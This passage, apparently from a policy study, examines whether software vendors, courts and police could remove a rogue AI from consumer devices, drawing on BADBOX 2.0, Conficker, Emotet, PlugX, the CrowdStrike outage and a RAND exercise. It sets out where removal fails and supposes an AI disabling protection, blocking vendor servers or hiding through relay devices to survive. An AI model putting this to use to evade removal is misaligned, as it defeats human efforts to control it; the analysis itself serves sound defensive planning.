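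Microsoft can still reach some of these PCs after support ends, because ending support is its own decision to stop sending fixes, and it can make exceptions. In 2017, for example, it released a fix for Windows XP during the outbreak of the WannaCry worm, three years after support had ended. Such a fix helps only if the PC still checks for updates or its owner hears about the fix.

On old Android phones, Google can still delete an app through Play Protect, but a kernel flaw stays unpatched if the manufacturer has stopped sending updates.

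Hundreds of millions of phones in China run Android without Google's store and services. Companies such as Xiaomi and Vivo run their own app stores there and send their own updates, so each would have to issue the order to its own customers. Apple and Microsoft can reach iPhones and Windows PCs in China.

Linux, a free operating system, has no single vendor. Many companies and volunteer groups publish their own versions, and each signs its own updates. An owner can turn the updates off, remove any component, or build a version that nobody else controls. Few people use Linux on a home computer, but this group may matter more than its size suggests, because people who run AI models on their own hardware are probably more likely than most to use it.

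### BADBOX 2.0

Anyone can build a device with the open-source part of Android without asking Google to certify it. Manufacturers in mainland China make cheap TV boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment systems this way, and sellers ship them worldwide. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* (March 2025) reported that criminals had installed a backdoor, a hidden means of control, on more than a million of these devices. More than a third of the infected devices the company observed were in Brazil.

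Some devices already had the backdoor when people bought them, and others downloaded it the first time they were turned on. Other owners installed it with apps from unofficial stores, where the criminals had put more than 200 altered apps, many under the names of popular ones. The apps worked normally, so owners had little reason to suspect anything.

The backdoor gave the criminals much the same power over these devices as Google has over certified phones. It contacted their servers and could run any program they sent. One component stopped the others from being removed. The criminals used the devices for advertising fraud and sold access to their internet connections, so that other criminals' traffic seemed to come from ordinary homes. A cheap TV box could not hold a capable AI model, but it could relay messages for one and help hide where the model was running.

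Google could do little about the infected devices. It changed Play Protect to block apps that behaved like BADBOX 2.0, but the infected devices didn't have Play Protect. It also closed the advertising accounts the criminals used to make money, which worked regardless of the device. The owners of infected boxes still had the malware, although Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) claims that these measures kept its "users and partners safe". That may be true of people with certified phones.

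The botnet kept recovering from attempts to disrupt it. The original BADBOX had infected 74,000 devices, according to HUMAN Security (2025). In December 2024 the German authorities took over some of its control servers, but it grew to more than a million devices in the following weeks, according to TechRadar's *BadBox malware hit after infecting over 500,000 Android devices*. By March 2025 investigators had cut 500,000 devices off from the criminals' servers. Red Hot Cyber reports that the FBI later warned the botnet was growing again because people kept buying infected products. Google put the total at more than 10 million as of April 2025. Some of the increase since HUMAN Security's estimate for January may come from a different way of counting.

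Google needed a court order to act against equipment that belonged to others. It sued 25 unidentified people in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction on June 27, 2025 (*Google LLC v. Does 1–25*, 2025). The judge ordered the registries that manage internet domain names to transfer the botnet's domains to Google. He also authorized Google to ask hosting companies to disable the criminals' servers and block traffic to and from them. These steps could stop commands from reaching the infected boxes but did not remove the backdoor, which anyone who regained control of a working server could use again.

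The operators of another botnet, Kimwolf, may have done this. In January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) published a screenshot that appeared to show they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. A source close to them claimed they could use the panel to load their own malware onto the boxes. By then, Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, mostly unofficial Android TV boxes. The FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind BADBOX 2.0.

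### Devices with protection turned off

Google turns Play Protect on by default on Android devices with its services, but owners can turn it off in the Play Store's settings. According to Engadget's *Before you disable Google Play Protect, here's what you need to know*, an employer or school can prevent users from turning it off on the accounts it manages, and people in Google's Advanced Protection Program, which is meant for likely targets such as journalists, must leave the program first. Google also stops users from turning Play Protect off during phone calls, to hinder scammers, according to TechRepublic's *Google Blocked 1.75M Harmful Apps From Play Store in 2025*.

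Google does not seem to publish how many people have turned Play Protect off. Engadget mentions reports that Google has removed risky apps from phones even when Play Protect was off. If the reports are correct, turning it off does less to prevent removal than owners might expect, and Google could reach some of these phones in an emergency.

Malware can also turn off protection. Conficker disabled Windows updates, several Windows security services and popular antivirus programs, and blocked access to security companies' websites. This made infected PCs much harder for Microsoft to reach.

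### Conficker after the fix

Conficker, a worm (malware that copies itself from computer to computer), appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just repaired. In January 2009, a few months after Microsoft released the repair, a third of machines still did not have it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses logs starting in February 2009 to measure how quickly the infections disappeared over nearly six years.

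They could do this because the Conficker Working Group, a group of companies and researchers, had taken over the botnet's means of communication. Infected PCs tried to contact 250 new web addresses every day for instructions, and a later version of the worm raised this to 50,000. The group worked out these addresses and registered or blocked them before the attackers could use them. Its servers recorded each PC that tried to connect. The attackers lost most of the botnet in 2009 and later abandoned it, so they did little to disrupt the cleanup.

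To compare countries fairly, Asghari and colleagues took the average number of internet addresses seen per hour and divided it by each country's number of broadband subscribers. Counting addresses over a week would have counted many German PCs several times, because a home connection in Germany typically received a new address every day, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months.

They then fitted a curve to the data for each of 62 countries. Infections rose to a peak, usually around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. After the peak, the number of infected PCs was

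H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the time since then in weeks, and γ is the rate of decline. The median value of γ was 0.009. After a year, e^(−0.009 × 52) = 0.63 of the infections remained, a decline of 37%. In countries with slow cleanup the yearly decline was about 23%, and in the fastest it was more than 50%.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national cleanup centers that identified infected PCs and told internet providers which customers to contact. Germany's center also offered free removal tools and a call center. The researchers found that countries with such centers did not clean up noticeably faster than the others. The difference had a p-value of 0.54, which means that a difference at least this large would be quite likely even if the centers had no effect.

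The centers may still have helped. Only a few countries had them, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, and Germany did much of its work on Conficker before its center opened in 2010. Internet providers may also have ignored the reports because the attackers no longer controlled the botnet. But a country that wanted to clear an AI system from home computers would need the same providers and customers to respond, and would want them to do so within days.

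Wealth and software piracy were better guides to how badly Conficker affected a country. Together, the level of digital development and the rate of unlicensed software explained 78% of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable PC. Among countries at the same level of development, those with high piracy had 5.5 times the peak infection rate of those with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared Microsoft would disable their software. This is a plausible reason for part of the correlation, but the data don't establish cause.

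In many countries, the Conficker worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on. People with infected PCs were therefore less likely than average to upgrade or replace them. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers had ignored repeated warnings, while others had cleaned their PCs, which were soon infected again.

Nearly a million PCs still had the Conficker worm in September 2014. About a year later, DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 internet addresses were still regularly trying to contact its control servers. These figures may not show a fall of 300,000 PCs, because addresses are a poor measure of machines. The same botnet had appeared under 12 million addresses in six weeks at the end of 2014. Asghari said in CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the people who still had the worm "might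 remain infected forever".

### Days to half and to 90 percent

A removal rule should spread faster than a full update, because the file is small and usually needs no restart. Macs check for new XProtect rules daily, so most Macs in regular use could have a new rule within a day or two.

It is harder to find out how long security updates take to reach 50% or 90% of devices. Apple and Google do not seem to publish daily figures for individual fixes. The available Windows measurements are old or concern larger changes, such as the move to Windows 11. The Conficker times in this table follow from the rates of decline that Asghari and colleagues measured.

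| Change | Time to 50% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Windows PCs install the 2008 repair for Conficker's flaw | Less than a few months | Longer; a third still lacked it in January 2009 |
| Windows users move to Windows 11 | Less than 1,520 days; 55% had moved by about November 2025 | Not reached by then |
| Conficker disappears from infected PCs, median country | About 540 days after the peak | About 1,790 days |
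| The same, countries with slow cleanup | About 970 days | About 3,220 days |
| The same, fastest countries | Less than a year | Less than about 1,210 days |

If infections fall by the same percentage each year, removing 90% of them takes 3.3 times as long as removing half. Removing 99% takes twice as long as removing 90%, or almost ten years in the median country.

The Conficker logs also give a rough indication of how many devices are offline at any time. Most infected PCs connected about once a day, and in one week of February 2011, most had probably connected to the servers by the sixth or seventh day. A vendor could therefore expect most PCs to come online within a week. The logs don't show how many PCs stayed switched off for months, and someone could turn one of these on long after everyone else had finished cleaning up.

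### A worked example

Suppose a rogue AI is running on a million devices, and the vendors order its removal. Suppose also that 90% of the devices are on a vendor's channel, 90% of those are online that week, 90% of those have protection turned on, and the removal works on 95% of the devices that remain. The number cleaned is

1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 692,550

which leaves 307,450 devices still running the AI, for the following reasons.

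| Why the AI remains | Devices |
|---|---|
| The device is not on a vendor's channel | 100,000 |
| It is on a channel but offline that week | 90,000 |
| It is online but has protection turned off | 81,000 |
| The removal fails | 36,450 |
| Total | 307,450 |

If the remaining 307,450 copies double every week, they return to a million in log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 307,450) = 1.70 weeks, or about 12 days. If they double once a month, this takes about seven weeks.

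These percentages are illustrative and may be too optimistic. Microsoft's cleanup of Sefnit left about half of the affected PCs at risk after two months, and Conficker infections declined far more slowly. An AI system that tried to avoid removal could turn off protection or block the vendor's servers on far more than 10% of devices.

The calculation also assumes that having one problem doesn't make a device more likely to have another. But the problems probably overlap, since an old PC that doesn't get updates is also more likely to have protection turned off. If 10% of all devices were off the channel, and these included every device with any other problem, the vendors would clean the other 90%. The AI would still be on 100,000 devices and could return to a million in a little over three weeks.

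### Why later rounds do worse

The vendors could repeat the order every week, but later rounds would clean a smaller share of the remaining devices, because the first would already have cleaned most of those that are easy to reach. If every round did clean 69%, and the AI had stopped spreading, fewer than 30,000 devices would be left after three rounds.

The 100,000 devices outside a vendor's channel will probably still be outside it the next week, and owners who have turned protection off will mostly leave it off. A removal rule that missed the AI on a device is also likely to miss it again. The main improvement comes from devices that were offline. If 90% of them connect during the second week, the vendors can clean another 69,255 devices, or 23% of those that remained. The third round cleans only 3% of those still left. After that, the number left barely changes and never falls below 230,500.

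If the AI is still spreading, weekly rounds are not enough to keep the number of copies from growing. If every remaining copy makes one new copy on a randomly chosen device between rounds, the vendors remove 69% of the new copies at the first attempt, but the rest add to the copies they already could not reach.

| Devices left after | If every round cleaned 69% and the AI had stopped spreading | If the same devices stayed out of reach and it had stopped spreading | If the same devices stayed out of reach and it doubled weekly |
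|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 307,000 | 307,000 | 307,000 |
| Round 2 | 95,000 | 238,000 | 333,000 |
| Round 3 | 29,000 | 231,000 | 407,000 |

A better removal rule would help with devices where removal had failed, and some owners would turn protection back on if the vendors warned them. For devices outside the channel, the vendors would need help from manufacturers, internet providers or owners. The AI could benefit from these devices without seeking them out, because each round of cleaning would leave a larger share of its copies there.

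## Who can order an intervention

Apple, Google and Microsoft usually decide for themselves when to block or remove a program, under terms their customers have accepted. A government can also order or pressure a vendor to act, and in the United States a judge can let police themselves send commands to infected computers. A vendor can act within a day on its own initiative or under informal pressure, but a legal order can take months or years if the vendor fights it.

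| Who acts | Legal basis | Speed | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor, by its own decision | License terms and store rules | Minutes to days | Few in advance; lawsuits and regulators afterward |
| The vendor, under informal government pressure | None, though US officials may not use threats to suppress lawful speech | As little as a day | Lawsuits afterward |
| The vendor, under a legal order | A court order or a specific law | Months or years if the vendor resists | Courts; in Britain, also a judge's approval in advance |
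| The police, with a warrant | In the US, a rule of criminal procedure | Weeks or months, in renewable periods of up to 14 days | A judge approves the method, the targets and the changes |

### The vendor's own decision

Under Microsoft's license for Windows, customers agree to receive automatic updates without further notice. The terms of Android Market, where people downloaded the DroidDream malware in 2011, let Google remove apps from users' phones "at its sole discretion" if the apps broke the law or Google's policies.

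Vendors need this agreement because US law makes it a crime to knowingly send a program that damages someone's computer without authorization. The law counts "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a program as damage, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. An update that deletes an app could easily fit that definition if the owner had not agreed to it.

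A vendor can intervene without a judge's approval, which is largely why Google could begin deleting DroidDream within four days of learning about it. Owners can sue and regulators can investigate afterward. The license may not fully protect the vendor, since European courts, for example, can disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts. If a vendor deleted the only copy of a model that someone had spent months fine-tuning, the owner might have a claim despite the license.

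Vendors also have commercial reasons to be cautious, because customers may leave a company that deletes their files by mistake. A vendor would probably act quickly against an AI system that was plainly malware. It might hesitate if many customers had installed the system on purpose, and a government that wanted it to act would then have to persuade or compel it.

### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone. The phone's user and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone imposed longer waits after repeated wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. The FBI wanted a version of the operating system without these limits so that a computer could try every passcode. The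 FBI needed Apple because the phone accepted only software Apple had signed.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The government argued that the Supreme Court had used the same law in 1977 to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialed. It also argued that one more version would not be a great burden, because Apple wrote and signed software every day. Apple could, it said, do the work on its own premises and tie the software to this one phone, as it does with ordinary updates.

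Apple replied that Congress had considered giving the government such a power but had not done so, and that a court could not use an old general law to fill the gap. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that forcing its engineers to write code would violate the company's right to free speech. More broadly, it worried that other prosecutors would demand the same help, and that a tool in regular use would eventually leak.

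The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The government was right that Apple could limit the software to one phone, but a ruling in its favor would have given other courts a reason to order Apple to do the same for other phones. Prosecutors were already seeking Apple's help with several.

On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government asked to postpone it because someone outside the FBI had shown investigators a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that the method had worked and dropped its demand, so the court never made a final ruling. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already ruled for Apple in a similar dispute in a drug case, but the government withdrew its appeal after someone supplied the passcode. No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act can force a vendor to sign software against its will.

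An order to delete a rogue AI would raise the same legal question. Apple's concern about weakening its customers' security would carry less weight, since the update would remove a threat. But the order would affect millions of people whom nobody suspected of a crime, and unlike the county, the devices' owners would not have given their consent.

Congress could settle the matter with a new law, but that takes time. In April 2024 it barred app stores from distributing TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold it. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025, after the Supreme Court upheld the law. They restored it in February, when the government assured them they would not face penalties.

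### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that compels a company to change its services so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers, as the civil rights group Liberty (2026) explains. A senior judge must approve the notice in advance, and the company can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

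In January 2025 the Home Office used such a notice to demand access to encrypted iCloud backups worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple could not decrypt backups protected by its optional Advanced Data Protection because only the customer's devices hold the keys. Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain instead of building a way around it, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025). British customers lost the extra protection, and the Home Office did not get the worldwide access it had demanded.

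The law forbids a company to reveal that it has received a notice, so Apple could not have confirmed that this was why it withdrew the feature, The Record reported. The Home Secretary also asked the tribunal to keep the existence of Apple's complaint secret. The tribunal refused to hide the bare details of the case, according to *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025), an announcement by 11KBW, the chambers of Apple's barristers.

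Britain dropped the demand later in 2025 after months of negotiations with the Trump administration, Henrys reported for the broadcaster LBC, but then issued a new notice that excluded American users. Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by CyberInsider. In August the tribunal notified Liberty and Privacy International of the complaint. Both groups had brought their own challenges.

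As far as is publicly known, Apple had still not built what Britain wanted 19 months after the first notice. The Act is about surveillance, so it is uncertain whether the Home Secretary could use it to make a vendor delete a program. Britain's experience suggests that even a specific law works slowly when a vendor resists, and that another government may help the vendor.

### The removal of ICEBlock

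Officials can get results much faster by making a demand without a court order. On October 2, 2025, the US Justice Department demanded that Apple remove an app called ICEBlock from the App Store, and Apple removed it that day. People used ICEBlock to report where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and it alerted other users within five miles.

ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued the officials involved. The *Amended Complaint* (2026), which EFF and a private law firm filed for him, gives his account and reproduces Apple's messages to him. Apple's reviewers and lawyers examined ICEBlock for about five weeks before approving it in April 2025. The app became widely known after CNN reported on it in June, and more than a million people had signed up by the time Apple removed it.

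Apple told Aaron that information from law enforcement showed the app broke Apple's rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Apple said the app's purpose was to give officers' locations, which people could use to harm them. In public, Apple also cited safety risks that law enforcement had described. Aaron replied that the app had not changed since Apple approved it.

The government defended its demand as a way to protect officers. Fox Business' *Apple takes down ICE tracking apps after pressure from Bondi DOJ* (2025) described a deadly shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas eight days before the removal. Officials said the gunman had meant to kill ICE employees. Aaron contends in his complaint that nobody has produced evidence linking his app to such attacks. He told 404 Media (*ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*) that ICEBlock was no different from map apps,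 including Apple's own, that report police speed traps.

In court, the government argues that Aaron has not shown that the government caused the removal, because Apple had its own reasons for moderating its store. It also denies making any threat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*. The first argument is hard to reconcile with what Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said on the day of the removal: "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". By mid-November 2026 the judge had not decided whether the case could go ahead.

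A judge in Illinois reached a preliminary view sooner in a similar case. Apple had also removed Eyes Up, an app for documenting ICE operations. The app's maker sued together with a woman whose Facebook group had disappeared after government pressure. On April 17, 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He wrote that officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and had hinted that the companies might face prosecution, according to Indiana Public Media's *Federal judge grants injunction for ICE tracker sites* (2026). The government settled the case in November, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026).

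Even a preliminary ruling against the removal therefore took about six months, whereas Apple had removed the software within days of the government's pressure. Such fast removal would be useful against a rogue AI, but officials could use the same pressure against lawful software they disliked. The publisher of an open-weight model might well argue, as Aaron does, that software is a form of speech.

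Apple left installed copies of ICEBlock alone, but many people, including Aaron, lost the app when they replaced their iPhones.

### Police action against Emotet and PlugX

US police can also bypass the vendor. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41 normally lets a judge authorize searches only in the judge's own district, which is a problem when malware has infected computers across the country. Since 2016, an exception has let one judge authorize a remote search if criminals have damaged computers in at least five districts.

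The FBI used this exception in 2021 against Emotet, malware that spread by email and installed other criminals' programs. Infected PCs contacted Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes and downloaded updates from them. Police outside the US gained access to some of these servers and replaced an update with their own file. *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), an FBI agent's request to a court in North Carolina, explains that the file changed Emotet's encryption keys and its list of servers. PCs that downloaded it then contacted the police instead of the criminals.

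The foreign police had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, and more than 45,000 of them appeared to be in the US and still infected. Only about 2,000 American computers received the file between January 26 and February 19, 2021, or about 4% of those 45,000. Some of the others were probably switched off or already clean.

The file contained a timed routine that removed Emotet from the PCs on April 25, but it did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. Criminals rebuilt the botnet that November.

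The malware PlugX was easier to remove because it had a built-in command to delete itself. Hackers working for the Chinese government used it to steal files, and it spread through USB drives. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled one version, and French police had taken control of the server by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. The FBI tested the deletion command to make sure it affected nothing else, then worked with the French police to send it to American computers as they contacted the server.

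The Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the US by the time it ended on January 3, 2025. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but the number of infected machines is uncertain.

The court set narrow limits on the PlugX operation:

- The FBI could act only on computers in the US, which it identified by their internet addresses.
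- It could delete PlugX and the files and startup instructions that belonged to it, but could not copy the contents of the computers.
- Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI needed nine of them between August 2024 and January 2025.
- It could delay telling owners until January 11, 2025, so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change the malware. It then had to make reasonable efforts to notify them, which it did through their internet providers.

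The Emotet warrants had similar limits. The FBI has also used Rule 41 to act on businesses' servers. In April 2021 it sought permission to uninstall web shells, small programs that gave hackers remote access, from Microsoft Exchange email servers (Justice Department affidavit, 2021).

These operations gave owners more protection than a vendor's update does, because a judge knew in advance exactly what the police would change. But they worked only because the malware ran commands from a server that police could take over. A rogue AI might have no such server, or might not run commands from it. The police would then need another way into each computer, and the vendors' update channels would be the obvious one.

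A warrant might also be hard to get. Rule 41's exception requires damage without authorization, so it would not cover a computer whose owner had deliberately installed an AI agent and let it run. The crime the FBI cited in both cases requires someone to have caused the damage knowingly. If an AI system had escaped by accident, investigators might struggle to show that anyone had committed that crime.

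### Where an order applies

A US court can give orders to Apple, Google and Microsoft because they are American companies, and each can send an update to customers in almost every country. Police can reach fewer computers. In the PlugX operation, the FBI needed French police to run the server and could delete the malware only from American computers. The FBI also got warrants for the American computers that would download the Emotet file, even though foreign police had put the file on a foreign server.

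Other governments also have power over the vendors, because they can fine them or keep them out of their markets. According to Apple figures cited in Aaron's complaint, the company removed more than 1,700 apps in 2024 at the request of foreign governments. Before ICEBlock, Apple had never reported removing an app at the request of the US government. A worldwide update would be harder for a vendor, because an action that one country ordered might be illegal in another.

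An American court has little practical power over the Chinese manufacturers that update their own phones in China, but the Chinese government could order them to intervene. Removing an AI system from phones in both countries would therefore probably require the two governments to cooperate. Neither government could easily use an update to reach the uncertified Android boxes in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet.

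European governments have the opposite concern, because they depend on vendors that obey American law. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court. A few weeks before the report, the company had promised to go to court to fight any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

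That dispute was about an online service, but Europeans similarly depend on US companies for operating systems, since no European company offers a widely used alternative. If the US government could make Microsoft delete a dangerous program in Germany, it might also be able to make the company disable a harmless one. Some European authorities, including the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, have begun replacing Microsoft's software with open-source programs. If they also replace Windows with Linux, Microsoft will no longer be able to disable their computers, but European authorities would have to build their own capacity to remove dangerous programs, since Microsoft could no longer do so.

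### What officials would need to know

In 2025 the research organization RAND tested how American officials might respond to a cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which a total of 50 people played the president's senior national security advisers. About a third of the players were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

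The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that no one controlled, and that these agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

In every run, the players' choices depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought the US would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could rule out the response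 needed.

Who was responsible would matter in much the same way before anyone ordered the vendors to act. If a company had lost control of its AI system, it could help identify the copies and might be able to shut down any that still used its servers. If criminals were running the system, police could seek warrants and look for the computers that controlled it. If a foreign government was responsible, a public order to delete the program might warn that government and give it time to change the software. The players also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate or an accident.

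Smith and colleagues found that some steps seemed worthwhile whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. The players were much less sure about shutting down equipment in general. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could coordinate a shutdown on that scale, or how much it would harm the economy.

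The players recognized that the government would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment, including foreign ones. Some suggested physical shutdown switches, in case an attacker had taken over the software. In two runs, players raised concerns about the switches' security and their effect on civil rights. Many doubted that the US could respond effectively once a rogue AI had spread so widely, and they wanted a detailed plan before a crisis began.

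The exercise dealt more with robots and infrastructure than with phones and home computers, and it recorded what people said they would do without testing whether it would work. Officials who wanted to use the vendors' powers would still face most of the same questions. They would also need to know which program to remove, how to tell it apart from lawful copies, and what else would stop working.

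Officials would then have to get the order to Apple, Google and Microsoft. Players in one run of the exercise pointed out that a rogue AI as widespread as the one they faced would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials might not be able to trust the phones and networks they would normally use to call the companies.

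## When the update channel fails or is captured

An order that reaches Apple, Google or Microsoft can still go wrong on its way to the devices. A vendor can send a harmful update by mistake. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows PCs. An attacker can take over an update channel and use it to send malware. Software with administrator rights can turn off a device's protection, so the vendor's instructions have no effect on that device.

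### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells security software, mainly to businesses. Its sensor, a program that runs on each PC, checks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike frequently sends the sensors small files of detection rules, much as Apple sends XProtect rules to Macs.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of one of these files, Channel File 291. Rules in this file could test 21 pieces of information about activity on the PC, but the sensor supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble, because every earlier rule accepted any value for the 21st item and the sensor never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an item that did not exist and crashed.

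If an ordinary program makes this mistake, only that program closes. But part of CrowdStrike's sensor ran in the kernel, so Windows crashed too. The sensor also loads early in startup, to catch malware that does the same, so many PCs crashed again each time they restarted. Macs and Linux computers do not use Channel File 291 and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*.

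CrowdStrike had tested the rules, but its tests also accepted any value for the 21st item. It had designed the program that checked new rule files on the mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 items. Microsoft had certified the sensor, but only with the rule files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike treated new rules as data rather than code and did not release them in stages.

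### Withdrawing the file and repairing the PCs

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

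The withdrawal protected PCs that had not yet downloaded the file, but it could not repair those that had already crashed. Someone had to start each crashed PC in a special mode and delete the file, and often needed a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that people had to do this on every computer unless their administrator could automate it. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help its customers.

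CrowdStrike tracked the recovery by comparing the number of sensors online with the number before the failure. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% were online on July 24 and about 99% on July 29. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete after 11 days, about 200 times as long as it took to withdraw the file. These percentages include PCs that never crashed, so less than 97% of the crashed PCs were working again by July 24.

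Most of the affected PCs belonged to organizations, many of which had their own technical staff. Repairing home PCs would probably take longer, because many owners would not know how to start their PC in the right mode.

### What carries over to operating system vendors

CrowdStrike's mistake crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, about 0.5% of the 1.6 billion that Microsoft counted in 2026. Apple, Google and Microsoft also write software that runs in the kernel, so a similar mistake by one of them could crash many more devices.

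The vendors usually release full system updates in stages, but they send detection rules much faster. In January 2023, a faulty Microsoft Defender rule deleted program shortcuts from the Start menu and taskbar on many business PCs. Microsoft withdrew the rule the same day, but that did not restore the shortcuts, so it had to publish a tool to recreate some of them.

In May 2026 Microsoft separated more of its security software from the monthly Windows updates. Part of Defender for Endpoint, its security product for businesses, began to receive updates on its own schedule, usually without a restart (Help Net Security, *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows*, 2026). This lets Microsoft fix a fault sooner, but a faulty update could also arrive outside the dates when administrators normally test new software.

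The vendor would probably send out a rule for removing a rogue AI this way too, and would be under pressure to send it everywhere at once. Testing the rule briefly first would do little harm unless the AI was spreading very fast. If the number of copies doubles every week, a one-day delay lets it grow by about 10% (2^(1/7) ≈ 1.10). That seems acceptable to avoid a mistake that could stop millions of PCs. If the number doubles every day, the vendor might have to settle for a test of an hour or two.

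Microsoft can reverse some of its own mistakes with Known Issue Rollback, which undoes one faulty change without removing the rest of the update. A PC presumably has to start before it can receive the rollback instruction, so this would not have fixed the PCs that CrowdStrike crashed.

The monthly updates are also getting larger. Microsoft uses AI to search Windows for flaws and expects to release more security fixes as a result, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery*. More fixes should leave attackers fewer flaws to use, but each one could also break something.

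### What Microsoft changed

After the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft tightened its rules for companies that make Windows security products. Members of its partner program must now release updates gradually, monitor the results and test their incident response plans (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). CrowdStrike also began releasing its detection rules in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

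Microsoft has also built a way for security products to work outside the kernel. Windows notifies the product of activity, such as a program opening a file, and the product can request that Windows block it. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* dates the general release to November 17, 2026, and lists CrowdStrike among the companies that worked on it. A product that fails outside the kernel can still slow a PC or block the wrong program, but it is much less likely to crash Windows. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* says that antivirus companies will not all abandon their kernel drivers immediately.

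For PCs that cannot start, Microsoft introduced quick machine recovery. It works in four steps, according to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*:

1. After Windows has failed to start several times, the PC opens its recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs.
2. The recovery environment connects to the internet and searches Windows Update for a fix.
3. If it finds one, it installs the fix and restarts the PC.
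4. If Windows still does not start, the PC returns to the recovery environment and searches again.

Microsoft turns this feature on by default for Windows Home and for Pro PCs that no organization manages. On managed PCs, the feature is off until an administrator enables it. The organizations that suffered most from the CrowdStrike failure would therefore have to enable it before another such failure.

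The recovery environment can connect through a cable or an ordinary password-protected Wi-Fi network, but not through every type of network that businesses use. Quick machine recovery also works only if Microsoft has published a fix, because it does not return a PC to an earlier state (Miller, 2025, *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*). By default, a PC searches for a fix only once before it offers the owner other options. A PC that crashed in the first few minutes of an outage might therefore search before Microsoft had a fix ready, and someone would have to restart the search by hand.

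Microsoft is testing a more drastic remedy called Cloud rebuild, which downloads and reinstalls Windows and its drivers on a PC that cannot start, according to Petri's *Microsoft Previews Cloud Rebuild for Windows 11 Recovery from Boot Failures*.

### Attackers who captured an update channel

People usually notice a faulty update quickly because their computers stop working. Attackers who capture an update channel often want to go unnoticed, so they keep the computers working and use the channel to install spyware on a few of them.

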